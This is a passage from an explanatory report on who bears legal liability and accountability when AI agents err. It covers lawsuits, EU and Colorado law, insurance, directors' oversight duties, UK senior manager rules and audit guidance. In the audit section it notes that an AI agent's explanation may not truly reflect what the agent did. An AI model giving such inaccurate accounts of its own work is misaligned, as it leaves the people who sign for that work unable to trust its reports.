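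More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison is weak, because applicants could get the same two outcomes everywhere but be rejected much more often where the feature was on. The argument about who was scored is stronger, because a person can't have lost a job to a feature the employer never used.

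Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

A victory for Mobley against Workday wouldn't release the employers from liability, and it might not help them recover money from Workday. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer that has to pay for violating Title VII has no federal right to make others contribute. An employer that wants Workday to share the cost would therefore need a contract in which Workday agrees to do so.

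### Defective software in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will soon give Europeans another way to claim against vendors. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product can count as new.

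The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to show that the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

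Claimants get some help with proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. In most countries they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

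Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses:

| What happened | Does the loss count under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A customer cuts her hand after an agent tells her a cracked jug is safe | Yes, as personal injury |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| An agent deletes a rental company's bookings | No, because the data are for professional use |
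| A retailer loses profit because its mixers never arrive | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A passenger pays too much after a chatbot gives wrong information | No, for the same reason |
| Screening software discriminates against a job applicant | No, discrimination doesn't count by itself |

The directive excludes these financial losses because it is meant to protect people's health and property. Businesses can bargain over such losses in their contracts, although the $60,000 cap shows how little a small customer may get. Consumers can also be left with financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

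Even the customer with the cut hand may face an argument about what was defective, because information isn't a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An agent's vendor could likewise argue that a wrong answer doesn't make its software defective. The customer could reply that the software that produced the answer was itself unsafe. Courts haven't decided this yet, but the customer's argument seems better, since an agent works out a new answer for each customer.

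Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then pursue the others under national law, where the contracts between them may matter. The directive specifically lets a small software maker and a manufacturer that uses its software as a component agree that the manufacturer won't pursue the software maker.

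Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an earlier stage and five with no visible progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), which brings the total to at least four of the 27. Austria had published only a draft by 4 December. Where a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. But national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

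The EU had also planned a law to help people prove carelessness in claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving such rules.

### When the deployer takes the vendor's place

Under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer, not just a user, if it puts its own name on another company's product and presents itself as the maker. It also counts as one if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement and then puts it into service. Januschewsky thinks someone who only uses ChatGPT at work doesn't become a manufacturer. A company that builds its own agent is more likely to count as one, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

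Article 25 of the EU AI Act has a similar effect on regulatory duties. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last case is the easiest to fall into by accident. Suppose the appliance maker buys a general office assistant, and an HR manager sets it up to rank employees for promotion. The company may now be the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to manage its risks, document its design and have it assessed before use, whereas a deployer would only have to oversee it. The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into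 a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have good reason to put such a ban in their terms, and the appliance maker should read those terms before the HR manager sets up the assistant. These duties, too, begin only in December 2027.

Colorado divides the duties differently. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people. It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

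Most of the remaining duties that affect individuals fall on the deployer. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, deployers must tell people before using the technology, keep records for three years and explain their decisions in plain language. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds that people can correct their data and get meaningful human review after an adverse outcome. The law also regulates developers, but a rejected person will turn to the deployer for an explanation. A deployer that doesn't know how the software works will need that information from its vendor, so the contract should require the vendor to provide it.

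The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### What insurance may cover

A company's existing insurance may cover some of the losses its agents cause. General liability policies cover injury and property damage, so one might pay the customer who cut her hand. Professional liability policies cover clients' financial losses from bad advice or services. Cyber policies mostly cover attacks and lost data, and crime policies may cover the loss if a fraudster tricks an agent into paying a false invoice. Few ordinary policies would pay for the unwanted parts, because insurers don't normally cover a company's bad purchases.

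Many of these policies were written before agents became common and don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders can't be sure what is covered. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the appliance maker's insurer adds the broadest of these to the company's general liability policy, the policy may no longer cover the cut hand. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a still broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. At a company where agents are involved in most decisions, that could exclude a large share of claims.

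Insurers worry partly about many customers making a claim at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $200,000 to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $2 million. If all the companies use the same model, the insurer might see no claims for years and then 1,000 after one bad update, costing it $200 million.

Others have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers claims against a company when its AI performs worse than expected. The insurer first assesses the system to set the expected level of performance. The policy might pay for the resulting claims if the warranty agent's accuracy fell from 95% in that assessment to 85%, but might not if it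 had been 85% from the start. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has its own safety standard for agents and links insurance to an audit against it.

To get such cover, a company needs test results, logs and a record of which model it uses, much of which it should have anyway. It also has to describe its controls accurately. If the appliance maker tells its insurer that a person approves every large order and later removes that person, the insurer may refuse to pay.

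After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over its customer's rights and pursue the vendor, but it faces the same cap the customer would have faced. The EU directive also lets an insurer that has compensated an injured person take over that person's claim against the manufacturer, and no contract can cap that claim.

Suppose the appliance maker had bought a policy that covers its own direct losses from agents' errors, with a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. After the vendor pays its $60,000, the company still owes its suppliers $260,000, of which the insurer pays $210,000. The company bears the $50,000 deductible and the $180,000 in lost profit, so it loses $230,000 instead of $440,000, before the premium.

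## What directors, senior managers and employees answer for

The appliance maker's shareholders bear any loss the company can't recover from its vendor or insurer. They may ask whether the directors should have approved a purchasing agent with so few people overseeing it, and whether anyone in the company will personally answer for the loss.

### Directors and the duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide how closely directors must watch a business they don't run from day to day. The leading case, *In re Caremark* (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring and reporting system. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the judge,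 William Allen, called a claim that directors had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight: failing to set up any reporting system or controls, or setting them up and then consciously failing to monitor them. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do.

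The Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Because the company made only ice cream, the court considered food safety too important for the board to leave entirely to managers.

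Two cases against Boeing's directors show how much a reporting system protects a board. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing overhauled its oversight, and the board created a safety committee. Shareholders sued, arguing that the board had lacked a proper system for overseeing aircraft safety before these changes. The court let the case proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, but the court dismissed that case on 13 August 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) summarizes the law as requiring a good-faith effort but "neither omniscience nor infallibility".

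Caremark trials are rare. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called the one involving Blue Bell's directors, which ended in March 2026, the first. An earlier trial, against directors of Meta, began in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. Bloomberg Law thought Blue Bell's directors would very probably win, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

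Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, so if it succeeds, any damages go to the company. Outsiders, such as the retailer with no mixers and the customer with the cut hand, would receive nothing from it.

### A board that removes its control staff

By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Earlier cases still give some idea of what a board might face.

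Suppose the appliance maker's directors approve cuts like Cloudflare's and leave internal auditing mostly to an agent. If the audit committee receives the agent's findings every quarter and discusses them, the board has a reporting system. Even if the agent missed a large fraud, the directors would probably win if they were sued over it.

The directors would be in more danger if the cuts removed a way they used to learn of bad news. Perhaps a quality manager used to collect injury reports and present them to the board twice a year. The company cuts that job, the warranty agent keeps settling claims for shattered jugs, and nobody tells the directors. For a company that sells blades and glass, injuries matter about as much as contamination did to Blue Bell.

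A written warning would make the directors' position worse. If the departing head of internal audit tells the board that nobody will be able to check the agent's instructions, and the minutes record no response, shareholders have evidence that the directors knew of the danger and ignored it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that shareholders support oversight claims with company records, which they can demand under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Warnings about matters other than products can also count. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and senior officers who fail to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct may have breached their duties.

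Delaware judges have been much less willing to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of risky mortgages. The duty is therefore more likely to apply when an agent hides injuries from a safety regulator, which may be illegal, than when it buys too many motors, which is a business risk.

The duty is also harder to enforce at a company with few checkers, because fewer warnings reach the board and it is harder to prove that the directors ignored any. Bongiorno and colleagues add that the opacity of AI complicates internal monitoring. Directors who have some reporting system but hear very little through it may therefore be fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits, even if they are badly informed.

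### Executives who sign the accounts

Executives also owe a duty of oversight, as a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's, but usually only within their own area. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes how the court allowed claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer of Teligent, a drug company, whose jobs allegedly included compliance with drug regulations, but dismissed those against the finance chief, whose job didn't.

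The finance chief has a more specific duty. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States to certify every quarterly and annual report personally. They state that:

- they have read the report and, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them
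- they have told the outside auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

The company must also disclose changes that materially affect its controls over financial reporting. If it replaces half of its finance staff with agents in March, its executives have to consider whether to disclose the change in the next quarterly report.

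Executives who knowingly sign a false certification can go to prison under another section of the act. An honest executive whose agent made a mistake has committed no crime. But the executive can't defend weak controls by saying the agent was supposed to catch errors, because the company's annual assessment under section 404 should have tested whether the agent caught them.

In large companies, the two executives rarely know every figure they certify. Many first ask managers below them to sign internal statements about their own divisions. When a company cuts layers of management, the remaining managers sign for more work that they haven't seen.

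Executives can also lose pay without having done anything wrong. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses calculated from misstated results. Suppose an agent records customers' deposits as sales, and the finance chief receives a $400,000 bonus on the inflated profit. If her bonus would have been $250,000 on the corrected figures, she has to return $150,000 even if she supervised the agent well, and the company is not allowed to reimburse her. The rule comes close to strict liability, but it covers only pay that executives shouldn't have received.

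### Named managers in British finance

Britain goes further in finance. After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to show which executives had been responsible for failures at the banks. The senior managers regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial companies. It requires them to make a named person responsible for each important area. Regulators must approve these people, and each has a written statement of responsibilities.

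*Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2017), a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act, sets out the main test. A regulator can act against a senior manager if the company broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove this. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably.

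No regulator has defined "reasonable steps" for AI agents, but a case about an ordinary IT project gives some guidance. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform run by an outside supplier, and many had trouble using their accounts for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. The fine was £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). According to the Bank of England, Abarca had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability. He had also assured the board that the supplier was ready without thinking enough about whether to investigate further.

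A senior manager whose company rents an agent is in a similar position. Testing the agent before launch won't be enough if the vendor later changes the underlying model and nobody retests the agent.

The regulators don't want a separate senior manager for AI. The chief operating officer normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a head of insurance claims could escape responsibility for an agent by pointing to either of them. The firm reads past cases as requiring managers to understand what a tool is for and what it depends on, test it carefully and monitor how it performs.

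In a harder example from the firm, a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in tests, after advisers warn that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, but considers the point open.

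The answer probably depends on what the manager did after launch. At 10,000 cases a month, 500 customers would suffer serious harm in the first month. A manager who had arranged to check a random sample would find out within days and could stop the tool. A manager who learned of the problem from complaints six months later, after 3,000 failures, would find it much harder to claim to have taken reasonable steps.

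### What the Mills Review says about agents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat customers, asked its departing official Sheldon Mills to study the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that the senior managers regime still applies and should stay. Mills reports that no company in his consultation wanted to change its model of accountability, but he expects strain as people do less of the work. He distinguishes five roles they can have. The examples in the table apply these roles to a bank's lending.

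| The person's role | Example | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A loan officer uses AI to look up figures | Well |
| Collaborator | The officer and the AI assess the customer together | Well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the officer decides | Well, though the officer may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares the loan and the officer authorises it | Oversight becomes harder |
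| Observer | The AI lends within set limits and the officer monitors results | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise |

Mills thinks meaningful human control will be hard to prove in the last case. He warns that regulators may be unable to find a person who was really responsible for what the AI decided. Accountability that is "clear" in this sense may mean only that someone is named in a document. The four conditions for a real owner (knowledge, power, time and consequences) are a stricter standard than that.

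He may also overestimate how much control approvers have. An officer who approves 300 loans a day has little time to judge any of them, while an observer who sets firm limits and reviews a random sample may have more control in practice.

Mills recommends that the FCA explain how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps, and that companies keep testing agents after launch and detect when the agents exceed their limits. His recommendations don't bind the FCA. Members of Parliament had already asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected a publication on good and poor practice by then.

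### Hong Kong's rule for banks

Much earlier, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, told them in its *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that their boards and senior management "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". It also ruled out a "black-box excuse", so a bank must be able to explain its AI to a degree that matches the importance of the decision.

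HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extended this to AI that deals with customers. During the early stage, the HKMA expects people to keep control of decisions and customers to have a way to opt out or request a review. At a conference in 2026, HKMA official Raymond Chan said the authority would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a problem with a bank's controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

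These letters make clear that someone at the top is accountable, but don't identify who. If an agent wrongly refuses 400 mortgages, the whole board and all the senior managers are accountable, and each can reasonably think that a colleague was overseeing the agent. The British regime addresses this by recording who is responsible for each area.

### Could other industries copy the British regime?

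Writing such statements costs a company little and soon reveals areas that nobody is responsible for. The regime also imposes consequences on individuals. Mills argues that companies racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, and that personal accountability makes this less attractive. Similarly, European airlines must name an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for its operations and carry them out safely. That authority matters as much as naming someone, because an executive who can't get money for more reviewers can't do much about an unsafe agent.

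The main difficulty is that the regime needs a regulator that approves managers, reads their statements and investigates them. Nobody does this for an appliance maker's purchasing department, and creating such a regulator for every industry would be expensive. Even in finance, regulators have fined few senior managers.

The regime can also make managers too cautious, or put them in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures they had little control over. According to Addleshaw Goddard, members of Parliament heard evidence that some senior managers struggle to assess opaque AI tools and that fear of personal liability may be discouraging their use. This caution may be useful when agents decide who gets a mortgage, but it is wasteful for routine tasks such as ordering printer paper.

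The regime therefore seems worth copying where agents can seriously harm outsiders and an industry already has a strong regulator, as in medicine or energy. Elsewhere, a board can adopt part of it by giving each executive a written statement of responsibilities and linking some of their pay to how well they oversee their agents. This would still depend on directors being willing to penalise a colleague.

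### What employees risk

An employee who carelessly hurts someone can be personally liable, but outsiders rarely sue ordinary employees, because the employer has more money and is usually liable too. For example, a customer would gain little by suing a warranty reviewer for more than the reviewer owns.

In some countries the employer can then claim the money back from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), an English driver backed his lorry into his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the employer's name, and Britain's highest court made the son pay. The ruling caused so much unease that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had acted deliberately or colluded with someone.

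In German courts, an employee's share of a loss depends on how careless the employee was. The employee pays nothing for a slight mistake, part of the loss for ordinary carelessness, and usually most or all of it for gross negligence. Karin Holt might owe nothing if she missed one alert in a busy week, but a lot if she switched off the purchasing agent's spending limit to save time. A court could reduce that amount if it was far out of proportion to her salary. California generally makes employers bear losses from an employee's ordinary carelessness.

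When an agent errs and no employee was careless, the employer has nobody inside the company to claim from.

Employees are much more likely to face a warning or dismissal. Suppose Maria Costa's company dismisses a warranty reviewer who approved several hundred wrong decisions. A British employment tribunal would ask whether the company had investigated properly and whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the reviewer for this. The company's records might show that the reviewer had 72 seconds per claim and had twice asked for more time. Dismissal would be easier to justify if they showed instead that the reviewer had plenty of time and never opened a receipt. In most American states, the company could dismiss the reviewer in either case without giving a good reason, so it could more easily blame someone who had little control.

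### Professionals who sign

Professionals such as auditors and lawyers answer to someone besides their employer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the brief when it was questioned. The lawyers had signed it without checking it, and their use of ChatGPT did not excuse them.

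Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, applied the same principle to AI agents in March 2026. Its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI as the first from any audit regulator. The FRC allows agents to carry out audit procedures with appropriate human oversight, but the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, "retain full responsibility for audit quality", according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reports that British accountancy bodies have said much the same about accountants' personal responsibility.

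The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers three risks. An agent's output may be wrong, an auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the agent works as intended. In one example, an auditor tells an AI tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses the controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable. At the appliance maker, the tool might approve both the spending limit and the supplier limit without noticing that one faulty update could disable both at once.

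The FRC doesn't require a person to repeat everything an agent does. People can review the work at chosen points, and the firm uses professional judgement to decide how much review is enough. The audit partner may therefore answer for work that no person has done or checked in full. Partners have always signed for work they didn't do, but they could ask a junior auditor why an invoice looked acceptable and judge the answer. An agent can also give an explanation, but it may not be a true account of what the agent did.

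An audit also shows how accountability and liability can fall on different parties. The lead partner of a British audit signs the report in their own name, but under the Companies Act this doesn't create extra civil liability for them. If the audit was careless, the firm usually pays the damages, while the FRC can fine the partner or bar them from auditing. The risk of these penalties gives the partner a reason to refuse to sign, and professional rules support the refusal. Costa's reviewer has no licence at stake and can't cite a professional rule when the company demands faster approvals.

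### Fewer people to rely on

Removing layers of management affects all of these duties, because senior people used to meet them largely by relying on others. Suppose a bank's head of business lending has eight managers, who each approve 50 loans a month and spend an hour a week with her. The bank replaces them with an agent that approves all 400 loans and reports the totals.

If a loan goes wrong, an investigator can now trace responsibility straight from the agent to the head of lending, with no managers in between who might blame one another. But she used to have eight people who read the files. If she now sets aside ten hours a month to read them herself, she has 90 seconds per loan. The agent's report can show that 3% of borrowers are late with their payments, but it may not show that a borrower's main customer is about to close.

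She may also lose some legal protection. The FCA's conduct rules let senior managers delegate their responsibilities if they take reasonable steps to choose an "appropriate person" and oversee the work effectively. An agent isn't a person, so she probably hasn't delegated anything by using one. She has to show that she controlled the lending herself. The bank also can't rely on her memory if she leaves. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* suggests comprehensive handover notes for a successor, who may have no other source of information because no managers are left.

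Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts. An AI agent is none of these people, though directors could argue that its report is a company record. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is also based on the assumption that people supply information, since executives must design controls so that "others" within the company bring them important information. No court has decided whether an agent can take the place of those people.

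The head of lending could keep two of her eight managers. If each chose 20 loans a month, read the files and explained them to her, she would know much more about how the agent lends, and the bank would still save six salaries. She could also properly delegate the checking to them.
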